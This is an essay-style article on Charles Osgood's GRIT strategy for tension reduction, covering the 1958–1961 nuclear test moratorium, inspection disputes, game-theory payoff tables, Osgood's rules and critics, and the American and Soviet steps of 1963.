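# Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT): Osgood's proposal, the American and Soviet steps of 1963, and unilateral restraint in AI

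## The arms race and the test-ban deadlock before 1963

Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for getting out of an arms race. One side announces and takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, invites its rival to reciprocate, and takes larger steps if the rival does. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the idea in 1962. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged a series of conciliatory gestures, which many writers have treated as a real-world test of GRIT, and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The idea has since reappeared in debates about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), where the open question is whether one developer or government could start a mutual slowdown by slowing down first.

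### Spirals and two games

Osgood had in mind an arms race driven by a conflict spiral, in which each side reads the other's defensive moves as threats and answers them with more of its own. Suppose a government tests a new warhead because it fears falling behind. Its rival doesn't know the motive and orders tests too, which the first government then takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither side wants a war or an advantage. But sometimes one side does want an advantage, and then a concession helps it get one.

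Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or to arm. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
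| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* points to A and arming is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Arming is therefore worth one point more, however much A trusts B.

The assurance game below differs in one payoff. A side that arms while its rival holds back now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than it gets from mutual restraint.

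| Assurance game | B holds back | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is still worth 3*p*, but arming is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Two governments that expect the worst of each other will still both arm, but only because of that distrust.

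If A visibly holds back first in the assurance game, B gets 3 by also holding back and 2 by arming, so it holds back. In a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, B arms because that gets it 4 instead of 3, and A gets nothing. Whether a conciliatory step is sensible therefore depends heavily on which game the two sides are in, and governments have to guess which one it is.

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation worthwhile. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Against it, a rival that always arms scores 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a rival that holds back scores 3 each time. With these payoffs, always arming does no better than holding back if the chance of another round, after each one, is at least one in three. Tit-for-tat is less useful once an arms race has begun, because two sides that copy each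 other's arming will keep arming until one holds back before the other has done so. Osgood meant GRIT to supply that first move.

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

Nuclear testing was an obvious place to try GRIT. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an overview accompanying a collection of declassified American documents. Fallout became a public issue in 1954, when a fifteen-megaton American explosion contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. In May 1955 the Soviet Union became the first great power to propose a test ban, as part of a larger disarmament package.

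On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear testing. It called on the United States and Britain to do the same and kept the right to resume if they did not. This resembled a GRIT step, but the Soviets gave up little for the moment, because they had just finished a large test series and the Americans were about to begin one. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower complained with some heat to the Soviet premier that the promise not to test came "in bold headlines" and the exception "in small type".

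Eisenhower went ahead with the American test series and told the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, to add tests to it because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of early attempts at nuclear cooperation between the superpowers, describes the argument within the administration over a pause. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought a pause would hurt the United States militarily. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would help because the Americans were ahead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, cared more about opinion abroad. He thought the Soviets faced little pressure to accept American proposals as long as the Americans insisted on testing.

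Progress on detecting nuclear tests made a pause easier to accept. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a design for a worldwide monitoring network. On 22 August, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, which he proposed for 31 October, unless the Soviets resumed testing. Any extension beyond the first year would depend on a working inspection system and progress in wider arms control.

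Both sides then tested as much as they could before the deadline. The Soviet government said that American tests had released it from its own halt. It carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the November tests freed the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension "for the time being". Strict tit-for-tat would have called for an American test. His restraint let a moratorium take hold, a declared halt that either side could end without breaking a treaty.

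The pause in testing came under strain within weeks. In January 1959 American scientists reported that underground tests would be harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. By February the State Department's Douglas Dillon was telling a White House meeting that the Soviets would not sign an acceptable treaty, and that American tactics should now aim at avoiding the blame. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to test again. Eisenhower overruled both that August, as Time reported, and extended the pause by two months. When the extension ran out, he reserved the right to resume testing but did not use it, and the Soviets promised not to test as long as the West didn't. McDonnell records that Eisenhower did approve one small exception, experiments planned for January 1960 with a nuclear yield below that of one pound of TNT.

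The two sides came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which an unpoliced moratorium would cover. They still disagreed about the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium (the Soviets wanted four or five years, and the Americans later offered 27 months). On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Goodby, a former official who worked on the talks, argues in his essay *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that this ended Eisenhower's last chance of a treaty. The bargaining continued, however, and Clemens and Griffiths (1965) list several further agreements on details that July and August in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the American arms control agency.

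John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, inherited both the talks and the pressure to test. An American intelligence estimate that April judged secret Soviet tests unlikely, because exposure would do the Soviets too much political damage. But the worry persisted, and in May Robert Komer, a member of Kennedy's national security staff, wrote that the military case for testing rested more on the growing risk of secret Soviet tests than on anything the United States would gain from its own. This is the fear of getting the zero in the tables, and it can push a government to arm in either game.

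Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev threatened Western access to West Berlin and took a hard line on inspection, and Kennedy came home asking how to break off the test-ban talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". In July his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to test. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his own military, according to Burr and Montford. His government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. American underground tests began two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons over 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of more than fifty megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever.

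McDonnell argues that the moratorium began when American officials thought cheating would be hard to hide, and that it collapsed as they came to think hiding it would be easy and as both governments turned from a long-term goal to short-term advantage. That seems right about the officials, but the evidence that changed their minds was weaker than they knew. Burr and Montford note that the new American data, which made underground tests look hard to identify, later proved misleading. The collapse also did lasting harm, because the Western governments from then on refused any moratorium without inspection.

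### Earthquakes and inspectors

A nuclear explosion in the air produces debris, sound and electromagnetic signals that distant instruments can detect. An underground explosion may produce little except a tremor, as thousands of earthquakes also do. The seismographs of the time could often record a tremor without showing whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it.

The Geneva network would have had about 170 land stations and ten ships. Its designers expected it to leave unidentified between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that were at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). But Hardtack II, an American test series in autumn 1958, produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, which meant that a bomb of a given size would look like a smaller and much more common kind of earthquake. Clemens and Griffiths give the revised American estimate as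 1,500 unidentified earthquakes a year with the same network, or 300 with better equipment. Soviet experts replied that the Americans had used poor instruments and misrepresented their findings. A country could also try to hide a small test by setting off the bomb inside a large cavern, where it might shake the surrounding rock too little for seismographs to detect.

The Western answer was on-site inspection, which meant sending a team to the source of a suspicious tremor. The early American figure of twenty visits a year was based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such events. If inspectors chose among them at random, the chance that a single secret test would be inspected was 20 per cent under a quota of twenty and 3 per cent under a quota of three. For a series of five tests, the chance of at least one visit was roughly 67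 and 14 per cent respectively. These numbers are only a rough guide to what the two sides were negotiating over, because real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, and a visit might still have found nothing. The number of doubtful events was also falling, and in August 1962 Kennedy announced that new American research on detection allowed fewer inspections.

| Period | Inspections a year the Soviets would accept | Inspections a year the West asked for |
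| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| Late 1961 to late 1962 | none | 12 to 20, then 8 to 10 |
| December 1962 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 10 |
| April 1963 | 3 | 7 |

Soviet officials called inspection espionage. They had some reason to, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way of opening Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev gave another reason for resisting it in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Clemens and Griffiths describe how each side's suspicion fed the other's. Soviet officials took the Western insistence on technical reliability for stalling or spying, and Western officials took the Soviet resistance as a sign that the Soviets might cheat. The dispute is a clear example of a conflict spiral, though it concerned a measure meant to end the arms race.

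A treaty that left out underground tests would have avoided the problem. The Western governments offered versions of such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962. According to Goodby, the Soviets turned them down partly because they believed the United States and Britain had a technical advantage in underground testing.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, secretly assured the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) points out that the leaders' own letters never mention this bargain, so the public knew about the Soviet withdrawal but not the American one.

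Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. He believed this matched an American proposal, because he understood that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. Kennedy replied on 28 December, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that Dean reported having named only eight to ten. That was already well below the earlier American demand, and Kennedy had hoped the Soviets would raise their number in return. Each leader therefore believed he had made a concession and was waiting for the other to reciprocate. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, as Kennedy wished, but insisted that inspection was unnecessary and that he had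 accepted it only to reach agreement. Talks in New York broke down at the end of the month.

Kennedy wanted a ban chiefly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and China's bomb programme worried him most. According to Burr and Montford, he would have considered six inspections, or even five. He also needed the Senate's approval, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could defeat a treaty there. American officials still disagreed about whether mutual restraint was worthwhile, as Quarles and Killian had five years earlier. The Chiefs argued that April that only vigorous testing in all environments could achieve or maintain American superiority, while McNamara thought the country would run greater risks without a treaty than with one.

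Khrushchev had returned to his 1960 offer, and the Americans had asked for more. He disliked the idea of foreign inspectors, was openly quarrelling with China, and until late spring rejected any treaty that left out underground tests. The two sides also disagreed about the order of business. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first, while Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to settle most of the procedures before the number. In their joint letter of 15 April, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces, they called this an impasse and offered to send senior representatives to Moscow. Khrushchev received the letter on 24 April. Five days later his delegate in Geneva called the negotiations there "a sheer waste of time".

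## Osgood's proposal and its early critics, 1959–1962

Osgood had largely expected the deadlock in Geneva. In October 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, he told a student disarmament group at Harvard that "disarmament negotiations seem futile" while each side kept confirming the other's worst image of it. He was still hopeful, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), because American and Soviet officials answered each other's hostile moves quickly and reliably, and he thought they might answer friendly ones as well.

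That inference is weaker than it looks, because a long record of matching build-ups fits both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the assurance game. In both games, a government arms if it expects its rival to arm, but only in the assurance game does it also hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. The record therefore can't show whether a friendly move would get a friendly answer. Osgood did have one small piece of direct evidence. Early in 1961 the Soviet Union released the surviving crew of an RB-47, an American reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy repeated that U-2 flights had stopped. Osgood said that the "editorial images" of both countries changed markedly afterwards. A softer tone in the newspapers falls far short of restraint in weapons, but it was the kind of change he wanted to begin with.

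### From the first articles to the book

Osgood taught psychology and communications at the University of Illinois and had studied attitudes before he turned to arms control. He published an early version of the strategy in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (Osgood, 1959). His institute at Illinois then issued an 82-page paper, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), which gave the strategy its lasting name. Osgood set out the strategy in full in a short book, *An alternative to war or surrender* (Osgood, 1962).

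In the first articles, Osgood mainly described a single good initiative. It should weaken the side taking it somewhat militarily without crippling it. The rival should be able to see that it was less threatened and have an obvious way to respond in kind. By the time of the Harvard talk, he was defining an initiative as an activity that is peceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". He suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases, or making the American early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. His 1962 book shifted the emphasis from single initiatives to a series of them, and gave rules for how a government should announce, time and enlarge the steps.

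The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a similar strategy, which he called gradualism, in *The Hard Way to Peace* the same year. He wanted to begin with symbolic gestures that did not change the military balance, move to real concessions once tension had fallen, and then negotiate disarmament. Etzioni gave negotiation a more definite role than Osgood did, though both men expected unilateral steps to make agreements easier to reach.

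### Why one friendly act is not enough

Osgood's psychology starts from what he called the mirror image, in which each side sees itself as peaceful and the other as aggressive. Each side finds confirmation in what the other does, and explains away friendly acts as a trick, a sign of weakness or a bid for approval from neutral countries.

Osgood had earlier worked on a general model of this kind of adjustment with his colleague Percy Tannenbaum, and their chapter on it is in a widely used reader, Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). They called it the principle of congruity. Suppose someone rates things from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), and then learns that a person or country they rate at *a* has done something they rate at *b*. The two ratings clash, and in the model both move to a common value:

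(|*a*| × *a* + |*b*| × *b*) ÷ (|*a*| + |*b*|)

Each rating is weighted by its distance from zero, so the more extreme one moves less. If an official rates the rival government at −3 and its conciliatory step, taken alone, at +1, both settle at (−9 + 1) ÷ 4, or −2. The official now thinks slightly better of the rival and much worse of the step. Two more steps, each also rated +1 when taken alone, would raise the rival's rating to −1 and then to 0.

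| Conciliatory step | Rating of the rival beforehand | Rating of the step taken alone | Where both settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Second | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The official treats the first step as a hostile act and the third as a neutral one, although the steps were equally friendly. One hostile act can also undo much of the progress. If the rival follows its first conciliatory step with an act rated −3, the official's rating of the rival falls from −2 to −2.6, erasing more than half the gain. These figures probably overstate how well GRIT would work, because they leave out Osgood and Tannenbaum's correction for disbelief. People often refuse to believe something very unlikely about a person or a country, so the correction would further reduce the effect of the first step.

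Suspicion is sometimes correct, although the model treats it as a distortion. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958, Eisenhower discounted the gesture because the Soviets had just finished a large test series. That was a reasonable reading, and a more trusting official could have reached it too. A government following Osgood therefore needs steps with no obvious selfish explanation and a rival willing to look at them again.

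### The rules

Osgood wrote most of his rules to keep a rival from discounting conciliatory steps. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, reproduces six of them from the book, including the rule that a government must announce its steps publicly and identify them as part of a deliberate policy. The government should state its general intention because a single act can be explained in too many ways. Once it has declared a policy of reducing tension, outsiders can check each later act against that policy. It should also announce each step before taking it. Otherwise the rival's officials can say that a base closed to save money, or that a test series stopped because the scientists had run out of ideas.

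Osgood proposed that each announcement include an invitation to reciprocate "in some form". He left the form open because the two sides have different forces and different worries, and a step that is easy for one may be impossible for the other. He did not want the invitation to include a demand. A demand turns the step into an opening bid, and a government that meets it appears to have given in. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 critique, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz makes this part of the definition, calling an initiative genuine only if no demand for a matching action comes before or after it.

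The government must then carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If it waits for a promise, it is negotiating again, and if it misses its own date, it confirms what the rival's hawks have been saying. It should also keep taking steps for a considerable time without an answer, even if the rival does something provocative elsewhere. A few steps are unlikely to outweigh the rival's hostile image of the government. Governments also seldom change course quickly, and rival officials who would like to reciprocate need time and several examples to win their argument.

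Osgood proposed that steps be unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible, so that the rival could respond without first having to trust anyone. This favoured measures such as a halt to atmospheric testing, which rivals could more or less verify without inspectors, over a halt to underground testing, which revived the dispute about inspectors.

The remaining rules limit the danger to the side that goes first. It must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional one. Osgood thought this deterrent gave it enough security to take small risks. The risks should grow only as the rival reciprocates. The steps should also vary in kind and place, across science, culture, trade, law and diplomacy as well as arms. A government that made all its concessions in bombers or in Berlin would weaken its position there and might appear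 to be retreating. Varied steps also give the rival more chances to find one it is willing to match.

Osgood had two further rules. The rival should not be able to predict the kind, place or time of a step before it is announced, which leaves it less opportunity to prepare a counter-move or denounce the step in advance. The intention must also be sincere, because a pretence would become "apparent to both allies and enemies alike". The second rule is more of a warning, since a rival can't observe sincerity and has to infer it from other evidence.

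The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold, who tested GRIT in laboratory games, restated the strategy in 1978. He left out surprise and sincerity but kept the other rules, and he made the declaration of general intent a separate opening move, where Osgood had treated it as part of the announcement of each step. Lindskold's version is more like a set of instructions an experimenter could follow, and later psychologists have mostly used it. Osgood also revised his own list. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear arms control, notes that the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first in case its rival defects. Over twenty years, he moved from asking for acts that involved a visible military sacrifice to stressing that the actor should limit its own exposure. This made the strategy more acceptable to a defence ministry, but it may have made the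 individual steps less convincing.

### A sequence of four steps

An invented case shows how the rules fit together. Governments A and B each have 200 bombers, and A's planners think 120 are enough to deter B. In January, A's leader declares a year-long policy of reducing tension and says A will announce each step a month ahead. The last column lists the responses A hopes to get from B.

| Month | A's step | What A puts at risk | B's answer |
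| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Publishes the records of its earthquake stations and invites B's scientists to visit one | Nothing military | None |
| April | Scraps 5 bombers in front of foreign observers | 5 bombers | Stops jamming A's radio broadcasts |
| July | Stops testing in the atmosphere for six months | Six months of test results | Stops its own atmospheric tests |
| October | Scraps 25 more bombers | 25 bombers | Scraps 20 bombers and proposes talks |

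A persists in April although B ignored the first step. B's first response is unrelated to bombers, but A accepts it and takes a larger risk in July. At the end of the year, A still has 170 bombers, well above the number it thinks it needs.

Suppose B doesn't answer in April either. In July, A takes a third step no riskier than the last, such as lifting travel restrictions on B's diplomats, and keeps the test halt in reserve. It continues this way until the end of the year and then stops adding steps, having lost five bombers. Osgood's rule on surprise is useful here because if A had published the whole programme in January, it would have had to choose in July between breaking its word and taking a large risk without any encouragement.

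Exploitation needs a different response. Suppose B uses A's test halt to run a series of atmospheric tests in August. A then resumes testing with a series of similar size and says exactly what it is responding to. It doesn't rebuild the five bombers or withdraw its invitation to the scientists, and its next initiative is another small one. If A did nothing, B would learn that it could exploit A's restraint without consequence. If A cancelled everything, B's officials would conclude that the policy had been a trick, and the conflict spiral would start again.

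The two situations are hard to tell apart. B's generals might have planned the August tests a year earlier, and B's leader might be embarrassed by them. Eisenhower faced the same problem with the Soviet tests of November 1958, and he could not have used any of Osgood's rules to predict that the moratorium would survive them.

### Disarmament, appeasement, negotiation and tit-for-tat

In 1960 an American reader could easily have taken GRIT for unilateral disarmament, because both had advocates that year. W. H. Ferry argued for disarmament in a letter to a Californian newspaper that January, and *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal Daedalus, included an essay by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm in favour of it and one by the economist Thomas Schelling on reciprocal measures. Some writers combined the two ideas. A working paper from 1960, part of which appears in The Harvard Crimson's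 *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, called for "independent American initiatives, by acts and not proposals", and gave the destruction of thermonuclear weapons as an example. But it based that position on a rejection of deterrence, which Osgood wanted to keep.

Horowitz distinguishes initiatives from unilateral disarmament more carefully. Unilateral disarmament means rapidly dismantling a country's entire military establishment, or at least all its nuclear weapons, whatever the rival does. An initiative is a limited step that must be small enough for the rival to match. He also describes unilateral arms limitation, in which a country fixes a ceiling for its own forces, publishes its plans, and says what it will do if anyone takes advantage. GRIT partly resembles this too, though a ceiling is meant to regulate the rivalry and an initiative to reduce it.

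Appeasement means giving a threatening rival what it demands in the hope of satisfying it. Under GRIT, a government chooses its own steps, takes them without being asked, and retaliates if the rival exploits them. A rival that sees only the concession could still mistake GRIT for appeasement, and so could voters at home. In its defence, the government would point to its capacity to retaliate and its public plan, which are more convincing before the first concession than after it.

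Negotiators trade promises and act once they have agreed, whereas under GRIT one side acts first and hopes the other will too. Osgood wrote that this approach was "more like courtship than marriage, more like a conversation than a prayer". He shared the negotiators' goal and thought such initiatives might supply the momentum their talks lacked.

Tit-for-tat is the strategy most similar to GRIT, and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier show how they differ. Suppose both sides have been arming, each gets 1 point a round, and B plays tit-for-tat. If A holds back once, it gets 0 while B gets 4. In the next round B copies A and holds back. If A has by then returned to tit-for-tat, it copies B's earlier arming, and the two then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2 points each per round. But if A holds back a second time, both get 3 in that round and every round after it. A loses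 one point by going first, and it gains overall because it follows GRIT's rule of continuing even when the first step goes unanswered. Against a rival that always arms, A loses another point each time it holds back, which is why Osgood kept unanswered steps small.

### The early critics

Many of Osgood's American critics objected to his picture of the cold war before considering his rules. He had contributed an essay to *The liberal papers* (1962), a collection that Republicans in Congress attacked and several Democrats hurriedly disowned. An article in Time's *Nation* section complained that the book's contributors blamed American hostility for the cold war, "and not the other way around". Osgood had written that emotion turned a complex world into black and white. Time replied that he and the other contributors had also oversimplified, by painting both sides the same grey.

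This was a fair criticism of the mirror image as a historical account. It is a weaker criticism of GRIT, because the strategy can work even if the two governments are not equally to blame. It does need some of the hostility between them to come from fear, which reassurance can remove. If Soviet leaders wanted only expansion, Osgood's steps would have failed, but his limits on risk would have kept the loss small.

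Those limits led to the objection that safe steps are trivial. A government can safely publish earthquake records whether it is peaceful or planning an attack, so its rival learns very little from the gesture. A step large enough to be informative may be too dangerous to take without an agreement. Etzioni accepted that the first steps would be militarily trivial, since they were meant to change the mood in which officials interpreted later ones. Osgood relied on small steps drawing responses that would justify larger ones. Both replies work only if the rival treats a low-risk gesture as at least slight evidence of good intentions. If it doesn't, ten such gestures are no more convincing than one, and the sequence never reaches the steps that matter. Signalling theorists later worked out formally how large a step has to be.

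Other sceptics expected the Soviets to accept concessions without returning them. *The Protracted Conflict*, a cold-war essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine on communist strategy in general, took a hard-line view. It presented relaxed tension as a trap for democracies that had grown tired of the struggle and might settle for "peace in our time". Averch (1963) made a more careful argument in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, written at RAND, a research institute that worked for the American military. He pointed out that the Soviets could use some formal agreements for strategic gain even while keeping to the terms, and that it might be difficult to tell a Soviet Union that sought superiority from one that sought stable deterrence. If so, the problem was greater in an informal exchange than under a signed and inspected treaty, because B could answer a real concession with one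 that gave up nothing.

Osgood replied that the size of each risk should depend on how the rival had reciprocated so far. A rival that accepts concessions without returning them gets a few small ones and then no more. This works well against a crude exploiter but less well against a patient one, which could answer the small steps honestly and wait for a large one worth exploiting. Bidgood cites a modern version of this objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who argued in 2018 that nothing in GRIT ensures that a side that was trustworthy at low stakes will remain so as the stakes rise and exploitation becomes more tempting. The requirement to keep a deterrent limits the possible loss, but the objection still applies to losses within that limit.

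GRIT also risked alarming allies. One of Osgood's own examples was withdrawing from a foreign base, which might reassure Moscow, but the host country could take it as the beginning of abandonment. Kennedy avoided this problem over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey by keeping the bargain secret, which a government following GRIT can't do. Osgood's answer was to tell allies about each step beforehand and explain the policy behind it. They could also see that the deterrent remained. He could also choose steps that threaten no ally, such as cultural and scientific exchanges. Etzioni later conceded some of the point. Looking back on the steps of 1963, he listed the increasingly bitter objections of allies, above all West Germany, among the reasons the American government stopped.

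Horowitz, unlike the critics on the right, sympathised with the whole enterprise, but he called unilateral initiatives "a strategy in search of a theory". He argued that believers in deterrence have a theory, which is that peace comes from strength, while believers in disarmament think some kind of consensus between the powers is possible. In his view, unilateral and multilateral steps are only different ways of acting on the belief in consensus, and neither explains why a rival should respond. He thought the advocates of initiatives had filled this gap by assuming that American and Soviet society were growing more alike, that officials under stress would respond to reason, and that altruism is as strong a motive as self-interest.

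Not all of these criticisms apply to Osgood. In the assurance game even a completely selfish B holds back when A does, so GRIT can work without altruism. It also doesn't require the two societies to become alike, provided both would rather avoid a war. Osgood did have a theory, based on the psychology of the hostile image. He can also claim to have taken irrationality seriously, since he designed the series for officials who would misread its first steps. But he lacked a good reason to believe that governments change their minds as individuals do. The congruity model describes how a person takes in a message, whereas a government is made up of departments, some of whose budgets depend on the threat.

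Horowitz is strongest on this last subject. He thought that rivalry with the Soviet Union had become so useful in American politics, and in motivating citizens, that Washington could hardly act on a friendlier view even if it were true. He also expected initiatives to frighten people whose living depended on the cold war, such as workers in arms factories, whom he considered one of the most bellicose groups in the country. Osgood could keep the steps away from the factories at first by choosing cultural or scientific ones, but a series that never reached weapons would not end an arms race. He joked at Harvard that the government spent far more on experts who predicted the failure of initiatives than on thinking any up, but the joke offered no solution to this problem.

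Osgood hoped that unilateral steps would rescue negotiations, but Horowitz wanted to reverse the order because he thought such steps became feasible once a climate of bilateral negotiation existed. He proposed starting with modest joint measures, such as fixed annual cuts in arms spending, an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and shared medical research on radiation. The 1958 testing moratorium gives him some support, because Eisenhower tied his offer to the opening of talks and both sides stopped testing only once the talks had begun. But by the spring of 1963 the two governments had been negotiating for four and a half years without producing the climate that Horowitz was counting on.

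## The American and Soviet steps of 1963 and 1964

By the time the Soviet delegate dismissed the talks in Geneva, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan were already looking for a way to bypass them. They arranged a meeting in Moscow through private letters. Neither the American nor the Soviet government had yet taken any of the public steps that later writers have compared with GRIT.

### The letters of spring 1963

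Macmillan made the first move on 16 March, when he sent Kennedy a 13-page letter. Most of it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, reviewed the history of the test-ban talks. He wanted a new high-level effort and raised the possibility of sending special emissaries to Khrushchev, an idea that came from his ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore. Goodby, who drafted some of the American letters that spring, recalls that the State Department was sceptical. Llewellyn Thompson, its chief adviser on Soviet affairs, was "suspicious" of the initiative and thought Khrushchev was too busy with his quarrel with China. Kennedy followed Thompson's advice and sent Macmillan a discouraging reply. Macmillan answered on 3 April with a revised draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev. On 11 April he and Kennedy discussed it by telephone, and from then on they largely took over the drafting.

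On the day of that call, Thompson handed the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a separate note titled *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. In it, Kennedy attributed the dispute over the number of inspections to "an honest misunderstanding". That allowed both leaders to drop the charge of bad faith, although neither had changed his number. Kennedy also offered to send a personal representative for informal talks, arranged to attract as little attention as possible. A government following GRIT would have announced such a step, but keeping it secret meant that a refusal would have embarrassed nobody.

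Khrushchev received the joint letter at a meeting on 24 April and spent most of the meeting complaining about the failed talks in New York. Thompson concluded the same day that Khrushchev was "not going to move on the test ban issue at this time", and suspected that he had approved new Soviet tests. Thompson was wrong about the talks, since Khrushchev accepted the personal representative at the end of April and the test-ban emissaries on 8 May, in a letter otherwise full of complaints. Further letters set 15 July as the opening date for the talks.

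Neither side had yet given up a test or a weapon, but the private letters show that both leaders wanted to keep talking even before Kennedy made any public gesture. Soviet diplomacy in Geneva gave little sign of this. On 26 April the American delegate there spoke for the first time of a possible agreement on a direct line between the two capitals, and his Soviet counterpart made what Clemens and Griffiths call a "blistering attack" on the Western powers. They suspect that Soviet leaders kept up the harsh language partly to protect themselves against Communists, at home and abroad, who objected to any bargain with "imperialism".

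The table below lists the main steps that followed. The governments announced all of them except the Soviet pause in testing.

| Date | Step | Cost to the side taking it | Condition | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy halts atmospheric tests | Low at first, since no new series was ready | Other states also refrain | Unannounced Soviet pause |
| June | Soviet Union prints Kennedy's speech and stops jamming an American radio station | Some control over news | None | None in kind |
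| June | Soviet Union lets UN observers go to Yemen | Low | None | United States stops opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation |
| June | Khrushchev says strategic bomber production is ending | Unclear | None | None in kind |
| 20 June | Both governments sign the hot-line agreement | Almost none | Joint agreement | Joint step |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a ban on all but underground tests | Atmospheric testing | Non-aggression pact, later dropped | Treaty signed on 5 August |
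| 19 September | Soviet Union offers to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit | Low | United States does the same | Kennedy agrees to talks the next day |
| 20 September | Kennedy proposes a joint moon expedition | Chance of a national triumph | Soviet participation | No acceptance |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves wheat sales | Political criticism | Payment | Soviet purchases |
| 13 December | Khrushchev cuts the military budget | A few per cent of published spending | None | American budget cut |
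| 20 April 1964 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain cut fissile-material production | Output they could spare | Parallel announcements | Simultaneous step |

### Kennedy's speech and the test halt

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June in his *American University Commencement Address* (1963). He spent much of the speech on attitudes, asking Americans to re-examine their view of the Soviet Union, praising Russian achievements in science and space, and recalling that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War. He said both countries were in "a vicious and dangerous cycle" in which suspicion bred suspicion and new weapons led to counter-weapons. Osgood described the conflict spiral in almost the same terms. But Kennedy also called communism "profoundly repugnant" and said the Communist drive to impose it on others was the primary cause of world tension.

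Kennedy's second announcement, meant "to make clear our good faith", was that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be the first to resume. Matthew Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes this as a halt to nuclear testing until a treaty could be reached. The pledge was narrower, because it left the United States free to test underground.

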